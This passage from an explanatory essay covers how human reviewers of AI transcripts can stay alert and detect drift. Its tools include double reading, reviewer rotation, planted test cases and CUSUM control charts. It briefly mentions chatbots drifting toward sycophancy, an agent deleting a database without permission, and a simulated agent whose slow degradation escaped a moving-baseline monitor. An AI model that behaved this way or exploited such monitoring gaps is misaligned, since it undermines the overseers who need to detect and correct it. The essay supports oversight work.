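The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women when they worked in opposite orders and 0.87% when they worked in the same order. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. According to its protocol, *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening* (2014), the trial was designed to detect one extra cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points, so a benefit that large is unlikely. Any extra cancers would have come to light through disagreements between the two readers, but they disagreed about equally often in both groups.

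At 30 of the centres the second reader could look up the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect. But the 16 centres that concealed the first decision had the same detection rates of 0.88% and 0.87%. Readers also did not follow the assigned procedure for 13% of the women in the opposite-order group, which could have hidden a small benefit but not a large one.

The most likely explanation is that readers' detection of cancer did not decline over a batch, so the new order had no loss to make up. A batch takes 20 to 30 minutes, about as long as it took for detection to drop in Mackworth's clock test, so a steep decline would have had time to appear.

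A transcript team could still use opposite reading orders for measurement. If two reviewers work through the same queue from opposite ends, transcripts that come early for one come late for the other. The team can then tell whether flags become rarer because reviewers change during a session or because the worst transcripts happen to come first.

### What a second reader adds

The English trial compared two ways of using a second reader, so it doesn't show whether having one helps. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* addresses that question with 99,013 mammograms, each read by two people who didn't see each other's decisions. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women, 82 of whom had cancer. The second reading therefore found 13% more cancers, but it also produced 530 more false alarms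 and meant reading every mammogram again.

A second reader's effect on the flag rate depends on how the team combines the two verdicts. Suppose two reviewers each catch 80% of problems and wrongly flag 10% of harmless transcripts, their errors are independent, and 2% of transcripts contain a problem.

| Rule | Problems caught | Harmless transcripts flagged | Flags per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 10% | 114 |
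| Flag if either reviewer does | 96% | 19% | 205 |
| Flag only if both do | 64% | 1% | 23 |

A team that adds a second reader can therefore nearly double its flag rate or cut it by four-fifths without any change in the AI system. Sending disagreements to a third person also affects the rate. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, first readers in England recalled 9.57% of women attending screening for the first time, and second readers recalled 8.86%. After arbitration, the final rate was 7.52%, lower than either. To track a trend, the team should keep each reviewer's original verdict as well as the combined one.

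The figures in the table are also optimistic, because two reviewers' errors are rarely independent. A second reader will often catch a harmful sentence that the first skimmed past. But if both have reviewed the same chatbot for a year and come to see its flattery as normal, both will pass the same flattering replies, and their agreement will be falsely reassuring. Someone who usually reviews a different system would be a better second reader for catching such flattery.

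### Time limits for baggage screeners

European rules let airport security officers inspect X-ray images of baggage for 20 minutes at a stretch before they have to take a ten-minute break or switch to another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, write that the limit isn't based on baggage screening research and probably comes from older vigilance experiments.

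Researchers tested longer sessions at an international airport for four months. Nineteen screeners kept to the usual limit, while 22 could work for up to an hour and stop earlier if they felt tired. Sessions averaged 20.8 minutes in the first group and 34.7 in the second. The X-ray system added images of weapons and other threats to the scans of real bags, so the researchers knew how many each person caught. Screeners caught 85.7% of these threats with the usual limit and 85.5% with longer sessions.

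This evidence against the limit is weaker than it looks, because there were few screeners and they differed a lot from one another. The study could have missed a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction, by a rough calculation from the published averages. It also provides little evidence about a full hour of screening. The 15 people who answered a questionnaire about longer sessions said, on average, that it became hard to continue after 39 minutes and that the ideal length was about 32 minutes.

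In the longer sessions, screeners' hit rate held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time when they were inspecting many images a minute. Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier airport study, where the hit rate of screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

In a laboratory simulation, Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had one group of screeners work for 60 minutes without a break while another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Performance didn't decline in either group, but the group without breaks reported more distress.

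#### Fixed session lengths

These null results matter because organisations write rules on the assumption that performance falls after a certain time. Besides the baggage rule, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues mention guidance that people who screen cervical samples should take a break every 10 to 15 minutes. A team writing a rule for transcript reviewers might copy one of these numbers.

A short limit would work badly for transcripts. At an ordinary reading speed, a reviewer would be about two-thirds of the way through the record of the five cooperating agents when 20 minutes ran out. After the break, they would have to work out again what the agents had been doing. A new limit could also distort the trend in flags. Mammogram readers recall more women after a break, so a team that shortened its sessions might see more flags and conclude that the AI system had got worse.

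Rest may still be useful despite these findings, because the English trial changed the order of the work but not the breaks, and the airport's screeners could stop when they were tired. Preventing distress is also a good reason for breaks, even if detection doesn't improve. The evidence favours letting reviewers choose when to pause, ideally between transcripts, and keeping the arrangements the same from month to month. It also suggests that a demanding quota is a bigger risk than a session of 30 or 40 minutes.

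#### Switching tasks

The baggage study can't show whether switching tasks works as well as resting, because screeners did one or the other after a session. For AI oversight, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people alternate between doing a task with AI help and doing it without.

A transcript team could hide the AI grader's scores for a random half of the queue. This would give reviewers practice at judging for themselves and measure how much they rely on the grader. If they flag many more of the low-scoring transcripts when the scores are hidden, they have probably been skimming the ones the grader passed.

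### Fresh eyes in factories and restaurants

Replacing a reviewer after months addresses habituation, and the best evidence on such replacement comes from inspectors who visit the same site repeatedly. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. Auditors from a single large company checked for violations such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. The researchers compared audits of the same factory and allowed for factories' tendency to improve from one audit to the next.

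Audit teams reported 4% fewer violations (about 6.2 instead of 6.5) when at least one member had audited the factory before. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to better factories. But nobody knows how many violations there actually were, so teams new to the factory may have been more observant or just stricter.

*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found a larger effect in Florida restaurant inspections. Inspectors new to a restaurant reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after the researchers adjusted for differences in inspectors' standards. An earlier version of the study found a wider gap when the previous inspector had visited more often. Jin and Lee think that inspectors pay more attention on a first visit, and that restaurants learn to fix whatever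 their usual inspector cares about.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) examined product recalls, an outcome separate from inspectors' own reports, after investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) visited medical-device plants. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant, and 57% higher after the third, than after the first. Inspection results also predicted recalls less reliably as the investigator got to know the plant.

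The figure for third visits is less certain because the study's appendix lists only 171 of them, compared with 1,285 second visits. Investigators may also have returned to plants that already worried the agency. INFORMS, which published the study, said in its press release *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) that never sending the same investigator to a plant twice could prevent about 100 recalls a year for $800,000 in extra travel. That estimate assumes that familiarity causes the additional recalls.

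#### What rotation loses

The factory audit teams reported more violations the longer their longest-serving member had worked for the auditing company, though each further year added less. From the published coefficients, a team whose most senior member had five years' service would report roughly 20% more violations than one whose most senior member had one year. Replacing a veteran who knows a factory with a first-year auditor would therefore probably lose far more than the 4% gained from sending someone new to the factory. Teams also reported about one more violation for every seven additional training courses their best-trained member had taken.

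An auditing company can avoid most of this loss by sending the veteran to another factory. An AI company with several products could move reviewers between them, but a team that monitors a single chatbot would lose their experience altogether.

Financial auditors, like people monitoring AI behaviour, read records at a desk. But Short and colleagues note that calls for rotation in auditing have focused on replacing the audit firm rather than the individual auditor. Changing firms also ends a commercial relationship, so it would be a poor test of whether one person had become too used to what they were reading.

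### The newcomer's idea of normal

A new reviewer hasn't got used to the system's faults, but the main objection to replacing reviewers is that the newcomer takes the system's present state as normal, as Pauly's fisheries scientists did with fish stocks. If a system grows more flattering over a year, both the outgoing reviewer and the new one may fail to report the change.

Inspectors have less of this problem because their standard doesn't come from the site. A new inspector can recognise a locked fire exit as a violation, however long it has been locked. The benefits of using new inspectors should therefore carry over best to AI faults that a team can define just as firmly, such as deleting a database without permission. Much of the standard for sycophancy comes from the reviewer's sense of how a chatbot ought to talk, and new reviewers get part of that sense from the transcripts they are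 judging.

Part of the gain from rotating inspectors may not carry over to AI monitoring. Enno Siemsen, one of the researchers in the medical-device study, suggested that plants relax their standards when they know the investigator. A chatbot doesn't normally have information about who will read its transcripts. However, something similar to the restaurants' behaviour could occur if a developer retrains the model on whatever reviewers flag. Retraining would reduce the faults those reviewers notice and leave the ones they overlook, which a new reviewer might spot.

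How much a new reviewer notices probably depends on their previous experience. Someone who has spent months reading transcripts from a different chatbot, or has worked with people in crisis, brings a standard formed before they saw this system. That advantage may fade within weeks as they get used to the system. It could fade even sooner if long-serving colleagues train them, because those colleagues will pass on their own tolerance of gradual changes. Training new reviewers with old reference transcripts and their original scores would avoid some of this.

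Ball, Siemsen and Shah also considered a milder form of rotation, in which an investigator may return to a plant but never makes two visits in a row. Similarly, a transcript reviewer could work on another product for six months and then come back. They would keep their expertise and see the accumulated change all at once instead of in small steps. This would need testing, because their memory of the earlier behaviour might still be too vague to help, as it was in the experiments on slowly changing colours.

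### Overlapping handovers

A well-designed handover can stop a change of reviewer from hiding a change in the model. The team replaces one reviewer at a time and keeps the outgoing reviewer on for a few weeks after the newcomer starts. During those weeks, both score the same randomly chosen transcripts without seeing each other's scores.

The table shows invented average scores for how concerning the transcripts were, with higher scores being worse.

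| Month | Outgoing reviewer | Incoming reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| March | 2.0 | – |
| June, same transcripts | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| September | – | 2.1 |

Without the overlap in June, the team would see 2.0 in March and 2.1 in September, and would conclude that little had changed. But in June the incoming reviewer scored the same transcripts 0.5 points lower than the outgoing one. The transcripts were identical, so the gap must come from the reviewers. Removing it from the trend gives

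corrected change = (2.1 − 2.0) − (1.8 − 2.3) = 0.6

Adding the rises each reviewer recorded, 0.3 from March to June and 0.3 from June to September, gives the same answer. Behaviour became considerably more concerning, and the arrival of a more lenient reviewer hid most of the rise.

Such gaps can be large, like the one between micro1's two reviewers. Among the airport screeners, individual differences accounted for 5.5 times as much of the variation in hit rates as time on task, workload, date and time of day combined.

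Scoring the same transcripts also requires much less reading. If scores vary as much as in the earlier sycophancy example, and reviewers are as inconsistent as the researchers at Duke, two reviewers would need about 140 shared transcripts to measure the gap between them to within 0.1 points. If each reviewer read a separate random sample, they would need about 345 apiece, because differences between the transcripts would add to the noise.

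#### What the overlap can't separate

The correction assumes that each reviewer's own standard stays the same. If the outgoing reviewer became 0.2 points more lenient between March and June, the true rise was 0.8, but the team couldn't tell from the table. To detect such a shift, the team also needs hidden reference transcripts. Neither this correction nor the one based on references removes the effect of changes in what users ask for.

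New reviewers' standards can move quickly while they are learning, as the student graders' did, so the overlap should start after the newcomer's training. The team could still capture the newcomer's fresh impressions by having them score a small set of transcripts on arrival, before training.

Staggering the handovers gives the team more than one way to compare new scores with earlier ones. If a team of four replaces one person every three months, each reviewer stays for a year and three remain through every handover. Those three can also score the shared transcripts, which shows whether the departing reviewer's scores were typical of the team. Replacing all four at once would save some double reading, but any error in the single comparison between the old and new teams would affect every later score.

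After both reviewers have submitted their scores, they should discuss the transcripts they scored most differently. A newcomer who flags something the outgoing reviewer passed may have misunderstood the scoring guide, or may have noticed a fault that everyone else had got used to. Old transcripts can help show which. If the team flagged the same behaviour a year ago under the same guide, the newcomer is applying the original standard and the outgoing reviewer has drifted from it.

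## Known problems planted in the review queue

Comparing two reviewers' scores shows which of them is stricter, but not how many problems they both miss. A team can estimate that number by adding transcripts it already knows contain a problem and counting how many each reviewer flags. Planted cases also make problems more common in the queue, so reviewers may keep expecting them and miss fewer real ones.

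Measuring how reviewers normally work conflicts with keeping them alert. A team should plant few cases and not comment on the results if it wants to measure normal performance. Keeping reviewers alert probably requires planting many cases and giving feedback, which changes the behaviour the team is trying to measure.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have planted cases for more than 20 years using software called threat image projection. It adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the software immediately shows whether it was fictional. If it was, the screener checks the bag's image again with the fictional threat removed. If not, staff examine the bag itself. European rules require extra training for screeners who catch too few fictional threats, and some airports reward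 or penalise screeners for their results.

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners' results on these threats predicted how well they did in covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past them. So results on planted cases can indicate something about how well people detect real ones.

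It is less clear whether the system improves detection. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners found the work more engaging. But those airports may have differed in other ways, and the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check.

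### Bursts of frequent targets

Laboratory experiments provide better evidence that planted cases can change detection. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which people searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without feedback. The researchers interrupted this task with ten bursts of 40 images, half of which contained a target, and gave feedback during the bursts. Participants then missed rare targets at no higher a rate than frequent ones. They also raised more false alarms, and their d′ stayed about the same, so they had mainly become readier to report a target. Later studies of airport screeners and of staff who check cervical samples also found this greater readiness, but d′ rose too.

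Becker and colleagues tested whether planted cases need to come in bursts. Their 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback helped students find more of the other Ts, with no clear difference between grouping the extra displays together and scattering them through the task. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting raised the hit rate from 68.7% to 74.4%. It helped even without feedback, but only for the letter the researchers planted most often.

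False alarms stayed below about 2% throughout, with no measurable rise. The researchers suggest that students had become better at telling targets from other letters. But the results would have looked much the same if students had only become more willing to report a target. If the false alarm rate started at 1%, a change in willingness large enough to explain the extra hits would have raised that rate to only about 1.5%.

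#### How long the effect lasts

The large skin-lesion study in *How one block of trials influences the next* examined what happens after a burst ends. Over six days, 803 people used a phone app to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, making more than 300,000 decisions. In each block of 80 photographs, either 20% or 50% showed melanoma, and people got feedback on every answer or on none.

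People were more willing to answer "melanoma" after a 50% block with feedback, and less willing after a 20% block with feedback. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block, and d′ hardly changed in any condition. The shifts in criterion were small to moderate (0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations). They were as large in the second half of the next block as in the first, and didn't measurably fade even when people returned a day or more later.

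Chen and Howe, drawing on earlier experiments, expected the effect of a burst to wear off within a few dozen images. The skin-lesion study has far more data, but people chose when to come back, and only 16% of the pairs of blocks were at least a day apart. Neither result shows what would happen over weeks of reading transcripts. Still, a team that trains new reviewers with feedback on a set full of problems may be teaching them to flag readily, which could explain a high flag rate in their first weeks.

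Caruso and colleagues estimate that feedback after every item strengthens the low-prevalence effect by about one standard deviation. A team that wants reviewers to flag problems more readily should therefore give feedback on a set of transcripts with many problems, rather than on every transcript in the ordinary queue.

### The cost in false alarms

Chen and Howe hoped planted cases could replace the second reader in breast screening. They had volunteers, mostly undergraduates, search noisy images for blurred discs that represented tumours. In one procedure, two people searched every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and used the time saved to search extra images that always contained a disc, with feedback. This raised the share of images containing a disc from 4% to 44%. Participants knew why the extra images were there.

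Participants found more of the discs when planted images were included, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. In an easier version with letters, the evidence of a rise in false alarms was weaker. Only 13 people searched with planted images, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the researchers advised against trying the procedure in a clinic.

For transcripts, even a modest change in criterion would produce many more false alarms and few extra catches. Suppose planted cases lower the hypothetical reviewer's criterion by 0.25. The reviewer now catches 86% of problems instead of 80%, but wrongly flags 15% of harmless transcripts instead of 10%. If 2% of 1,000 real transcripts contain a problem, the reviewer catches about one more problem and raises about 50 more false alarms. The flag rate for real transcripts also rises from 11.4% to 16.5%, so the AI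 system appears to get worse in the week the planting starts.

Planted cases at the rate airports use may be too few to have much effect either way. Adding 30 to those 1,000 transcripts raises prevalence from 2% to about 5%. Matching the 44% in Chen and Howe's experiment would take 750 planted cases, so reviewers would have to read 75% more transcripts.

### How many planted cases a team needs

Anthropic planted one dangerous command per tester, which was enough to estimate the hit rate of a large group but not of any one person. Tracking a single reviewer takes many planted cases. If the reviewer finds 16 of 20, the best estimate of their hit rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%.

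| Planted | Found | 95% confidence interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58% to 92% |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% |
| 150 | 120 | 73% to 86% |
| 400 | 320 | 76% to 84% |

If the reviewer's true hit rate then fell to 66%, they would find about 13 of the next 20. A difference of three transcripts could easily be chance. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂, the number of planted cases needed in each period is roughly

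n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall in hit rate from 80% to 66% takes about 150 planted cases before the change and 150 after. A reviewer who reads 40 transcripts a day, 3% of them planted, would need six months of work to get through 150. Eight such reviewers together would need about three weeks. Pooling their results gives a usable estimate of the team's overall hit rate, but it can't show which reviewer has changed. Each reviewer should read about the same share of the planted cases in both periods, because otherwise a change in who read them could look like a change in performance.

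Comparing reviewers with one another also takes many planted cases. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 fictional threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between people. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 would take nearly 400 threats per screener, by the standard formula they used.

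Even 100 planted cases are enough only if they are so hard that reviewers catch fewer than 90% of them on average. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, studied 333 screeners of cabin baggage who caught nearly all the fictional threats. Individual scores on odd and even days correlated at only 0.33, even over seven months. For 74 screeners of checked baggage, who saw harder threats, the correlation was 0.70 after one month.

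#### Planting harmless cases too

A team also can't compare reviewers on hit rates alone, because some flag much more readily than others. In Hofer and Schwaninger's study, individual cabin baggage screeners flagged from 0% to 19% of bags without a fictional threat.

The system for checked baggage also planted images of harmless bags, which gave a proper false-alarm rate. The system for cabin baggage grouped together all alarms that weren't for planted threats, including alarms for real threats. A transcript team can avoid this problem, and calculate both d′ and c, by also planting transcripts that several careful readers have judged harmless.

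### Planted cases and gradual change

A blatant planted case tests whether a reviewer is paying attention, but it's a poor test of whether their standard has moved, because a stricter criterion mostly affects borderline cases. In the earlier examples, the large rise in criterion cut the hypothetical reviewer's hit rate from 80% to 66%. The table applies the same rise to problems of different severity.

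| Planted problem | Flagged at the start | Flagged later | Planted cases needed in each period to detect the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 50% | 33% | About 130 |
| Typical | 80% | 66% | About 150 |
| Blatant | 99% | 97% | About 800 |

A team should therefore plant cases at several levels of severity and keep the mix the same every month. A drop in flags only for borderline cases suggests that reviewers have adopted a stricter criterion for what counts as a problem, while a drop at every level suggests lapses of attention. Even if reviewers disagree about whether a borderline case is a problem, the team can measure whether they flag it less often than before, much as it does with reference transcripts.

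This monthly mix measures the reviewers' standard, but not whether they would notice the AI system getting worse. To test that, a team could plant flattery that becomes slightly stronger each week and see when reviewers report a trend. Nobody seems to have tried this in transcript review. Threat image projection doesn't plant threats in a graded order, because the software chooses them at random. The closest study in the research on gradual wrongdoing is the penny-jar experiment, which didn't replicate.

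A graded series would also need far more than a few planted cases. If 3% of the queue is planted and the average sycophancy of those cases rises by 0.20, the average for the whole queue rises by only 0.006, which is too small to expect reviewers to notice. The series would have to make up most of what they read, so the team would need a separate practice queue.

Half of the reviewers could read the practice transcripts in order of increasing flattery, and the other half in random order. If the first group passed flattering replies that the second group flagged, the gradual increase probably changed their standard. If the first group applied the same standard as the second but never mentioned a trend, they could judge single transcripts well without noticing the change.

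### How planted cases can mislead

#### Reviewers recognise them

Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate the realism of 600 images from their own airport that contained fictional threats. After correcting for the mix of images in the sample, the researchers estimated that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the threat seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, an implausible place to hide it. The problem affected 65% of images of loose items in trays but 8% of images of bags.

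Screeners at the airport caught 88% of the fictional threats, but Riz à Porta and colleagues think screeners would probably catch a smaller share of real ones. The researchers also warn that screeners might start looking for signs of editing instead of weapons. Penalties for missing planted cases would presumably make that more tempting.

Reviewers could recognise an AI-written planted transcript because the user sounds too tidy or the failure is too obvious. Real transcripts from past incidents look more natural, but if the team takes them all from problems its reviewers caught, it leaves out the kinds they tend to miss, and the measured hit rate will be too high. The team should include problems found in other ways, such as through users' complaints.

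#### Reviewers look only for the planted kinds

In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, students looked for two letters, but some students saw only one of the two in the planted displays. Planting didn't measurably help those students find the other letter. Eye tracking in a further experiment showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often. Chen and Howe describe a similar result with luggage, where showing a water bottle as a target in 44% of images didn't help people find a gun that appeared in 1%.

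If the fault in most planted transcripts is a missing referral to a crisis line, reviewers may learn to check for referrals and pay less attention to other faults, such as flattery. A team can vary the planted cases, but it can't plant a fault that nobody has thought of. Good results on planted cases are therefore weak evidence that reviewers would notice a new kind of misbehaviour.

#### Planted cases get into the statistics

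Suppose a team adds 30 planted problems to 1,000 real transcripts and forgets to remove them from its weekly figures. The reviewer flags 114 of the real transcripts and 24 of the planted ones. This raises the flag rate from 11.4% to 13.4%, a larger increase than if the real problems had doubled. The developer might also investigate an incident that never happened, or train a model on an invented conversation.

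The team should keep a list of the planted cases, hidden from reviewers, and remove those cases before calculating anything. Removing them doesn't undo their effect on how reviewers judge the real transcripts, so the share of planted cases should stay the same from month to month.

### What AI sorting does to the queue

An AI grader that chooses which transcripts people read can raise the prevalence of problems in their queue without any planted cases. Suppose 2% of 10,000 transcripts contain a problem, and the grader passes on 80% of the bad ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Reviewers receive 160 bad transcripts and 490 harmless ones, so nearly 25% of their queue is bad. Becker and colleagues reached about the same level in their first experiment by planting displays.

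But if the team improved the grader so that it sent only 2% of harmless transcripts to the queue, the prevalence of problems there would rise to about 45%, which might shift reviewers' standards.

Reviewers would also never see the 40 bad transcripts that the grader held back. If those contained a new kind of fault, the queue could look fine while the fault spread. Planting some cases before the grader sorts the transcripts can help measure this loss. If the grader passes on 80% of these cases and reviewers catch 80% of what reaches them, the whole process finds only 64%. To measure the reviewers alone, the team has to plant cases after the sorting.

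Neither kind of planted case shows how common problems are in real traffic, or whether new ones have appeared. To find out, people need to read a random sample of transcripts that the grader hasn't sorted. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if reviewers made no mistakes, finding 20 bad transcripts in a random 1,000 would give an estimate of 2% with an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%.

The team could shuffle the random sample into the sorted queue without labelling it, then count the two groups separately. Reviewers would then likely judge both by the same standard, although they would probably catch more suspicious cases if they read those first.

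## Statistical alarms for drift

The share of transcripts with a problem varies by chance from week to week, even when nothing has changed. A drift alarm is a statistical rule for deciding when a rate or score has moved further from its baseline than chance would easily explain. Because the baseline is a stored number, it doesn't fade as a reviewer's memory does, so an alarm can catch changes that are too gradual for people to notice. But the alarm depends entirely on scores from reviewers or AI graders.

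### Control charts

In the 1920s, Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs began plotting factory measurements on charts with upper and lower limits. The limits usually lie three standard deviations from the normal average, and staff investigate when a point falls outside them.

A review team could plot the weekly share of transcripts with a confirmed problem and raise an alarm when it crosses an upper limit. Suppose that share is normally 1% and the team reads 1,000 transcripts a week. Chance alone gives the weekly figure a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points, so a limit three standard deviations above normal is 1.94%. A jump to 3% would almost certainly cross the limit in the first week. After a rise to 1.5%, each week has only about a one-in-eight chance of crossing it, so an alarm would take about eight weeks on average. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* explains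 that Shewhart charts, like this one, catch large shifts quickly but are insensitive to small ones.

Small shifts get through because the rule considers each week alone. Ten weeks in a row at about 1.5% would be extremely unlikely if the true rate were still 1%, but no single week would trigger the alarm. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which S. W. Roberts proposed, combines the weeks:

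new average = 0.2 × this week's rate + 0.8 × previous average

The latest week counts for 20% of the average, the week before for 16%, and each earlier week for less. Averaging removes much of the chance variation, so the upper limit falls from 1.94% to 1.31%. After a lasting rise to 1.5%, the average would typically cross that limit in about five weeks instead of eight.

### The cumulative sum

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence one transcript at a time. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. The team chooses a baseline rate and a worse rate that it wants to catch, here 1% and 2%. Each transcript then gets a weight w, the logarithm of how much likelier its result would be at the worse rate than at the baseline:

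- For a transcript with a problem, w = ln(0.02 / 0.01) = 0.693.
- For a transcript without one, w = ln(0.98 / 0.99) = −0.0102.

The running total is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + w)

and the alarm sounds when S reaches a threshold h. In 100 transcripts at the baseline rate, one problem and 99 harmless transcripts change the total by −0.31 on average. At the worse rate, two problems and 98 harmless transcripts change it by +0.39. The total therefore tends to fall before the change and rise after it.

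The total can't go below zero. Without that floor, a long run of good results would push the total far below zero, and it would have to climb back before it could trigger an alarm. *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), which applies the method to radio signals, gives this as the reason for resetting the total to zero.

With a threshold of 4, the alarm needs at least six problems, because five add only 3.47. The standard approximations for a total that starts at zero are

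average delay ≈ (h − 1 + e^−h) / 0.00391

average gap between false alarms ≈ (e^h − h − 1) / 0.00312

where 0.00391 is the average rise per transcript at the 2% rate and 0.00312 is the average fall at the 1% rate.

| Threshold | Transcripts until a doubling triggers the alarm | Transcripts between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 520 | 5,200 |
| 4 | 770 | 16,000 |
| 5 | 1,020 | 46,000 |
| 6 | 1,280 | 127,000 |

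The true figures are somewhat higher, because the last problem usually pushes the total past the threshold. At 1,000 transcripts a week, a threshold of 4 detects a doubling in under a week and produces a false alarm about every four months. Raising the threshold to 6 adds only about four days to the delay, and false alarms are then more than two years apart.

Raising the threshold is a good trade-off because the detection delay grows steadily while the time between false alarms multiplies. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026) proves that this time grows at least exponentially with the threshold for a CUSUM on a different kind of score.

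Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that no other chart with the same gap between false alarms catches the chosen shift sooner than a CUSUM. But the team has to guess the size of that shift. With a threshold of 4, the CUSUM designed for a rise to 2% would take about 1,900 transcripts to catch a rise to 1.5% and about 150 to catch a rise to 5%.

#### What can spoil the settings

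These figures assume the team knows its normal rate. If the team found ten problems in 1,000 transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. If the true rate were 1.3%, false alarms would come about every 3,600 transcripts instead of every 16,000. Measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 transcripts.

The calculation also assumes that problems occur independently. Xie (2026) points out in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that this assumption is hard to defend for language models, because users adapt to earlier replies and tools create feedback loops. If one user produces three bad transcripts in an afternoon, they add 2.08 to the total, and a second such user would set off the alarm. A team can reduce this effect by counting each user or incident once.

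Most teams will want several charts, for sycophancy, bad advice, deleted files and so on. Twenty charts that each give a false alarm every 16,000 transcripts would together give one every 800. To restore the overall rate to one every 16,000, the team would have to raise every threshold to about 6.9, which would increase the delay in detecting a doubling from 770 transcripts to about 1,500.

Alarm settings that work for one model may fail for another. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers tuned alarms on conversations with GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to two other models. A CUSUM caught deliberately introduced drift in 6 of 18 conversations with the first model and 1 of 18 with the second. A simpler rule caught it in 11 and 16, respectively, but also sounded in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without such drift. In another part of the study,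 performance began to decline at the first turn, which left no unaffected period to use as a baseline.

ISO's *Control charts* (2021) gives standard procedures for using CUSUM charts in factories and elsewhere, including for yes-or-no data. A team reviewing transcripts would still have to check the false-alarm rate on its own past data.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Suppose the rate of problems starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 points a week, and the team reads 1,000 transcripts a week.

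| Comparison | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 with week 0 | 0.1 points | 0.46 points |
| Week 20 with week 19 | 0.1 points | 0.76 points |
| Week 20 with week 0 | 2.0 points | 0.62 points |

The rise from one week to the next is always far too small to distinguish from chance, but by week 20 the rate is more than three standard errors above its starting value. The CUSUM with a fixed 1% baseline would probably trigger an alarm within about eight weeks.

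A baseline that moves with recent weeks would hide the rise, as it did for the reviewer who treated the last four months as normal. Each week's rate would be only 0.25 points above the average of the previous four weeks.

#### When the world changes

A fixed baseline can raise false alarms when behaviour ought to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) simulated five AI agents that answered questions and learned from one another. Ten of the 50 questions had answers that changed over time, as the answer to a question about the weather would, so a properly working agent had to change its answers. A chart with a fixed baseline repeatedly raised alarms about this ordinary learning, while a chart that used the previous 200 steps as its baseline mostly did not.

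The researchers then made one agent give the others a useless stock phrase up to 75% of the time. When the agent reached that level within ten steps, the chart with the moving baseline raised clear alarms. When the agent took 800 steps to reach it, the scores mostly stayed within the limits, even though the other agents' accuracy slowly fell and stayed down.

Helm and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a chart with a moving baseline can no longer detect a lasting shift once the shift fills the whole baseline period. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness. It keeps some evidence from the transition, but almost none if the change is slow enough. Helm and colleagues also conjecture that no monitor can both ignore legitimate change and catch every adversary. The warning also applies to ordinary model drift, which is not deliberate but can be just as slow.

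A review team can also let a person decide when the baseline changes, an option the simulation left out. If a company opens its chatbot to schools, the new conversations will differ from the old ones for good reason. The team could measure a new baseline for school conversations and keep the original one for everything else. It should record who approved the change and why.

Even approved changes can add up, as they did at NASA before the Challenger accident. For the kinds of conversation that haven't changed, the team should therefore keep comparing current behaviour with the first baseline, even after approving several newer ones.

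### Searching for changes nobody specified

To use a CUSUM, someone must decide in advance what to count. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns what to look for as the texts arrive.

The method treats monitoring as a betting game. Before each new text arrives, a program uses the earlier ones to guess what has changed, for example that restaurant reviews now mention the atmosphere more often. The program gains imaginary money if the new text fits the guess better than stored older texts do on average, and loses money if it fits worse. If nothing has changed, no strategy can be expected to make a profit, however often the program revises its guess, so a large profit is evidence of a change.

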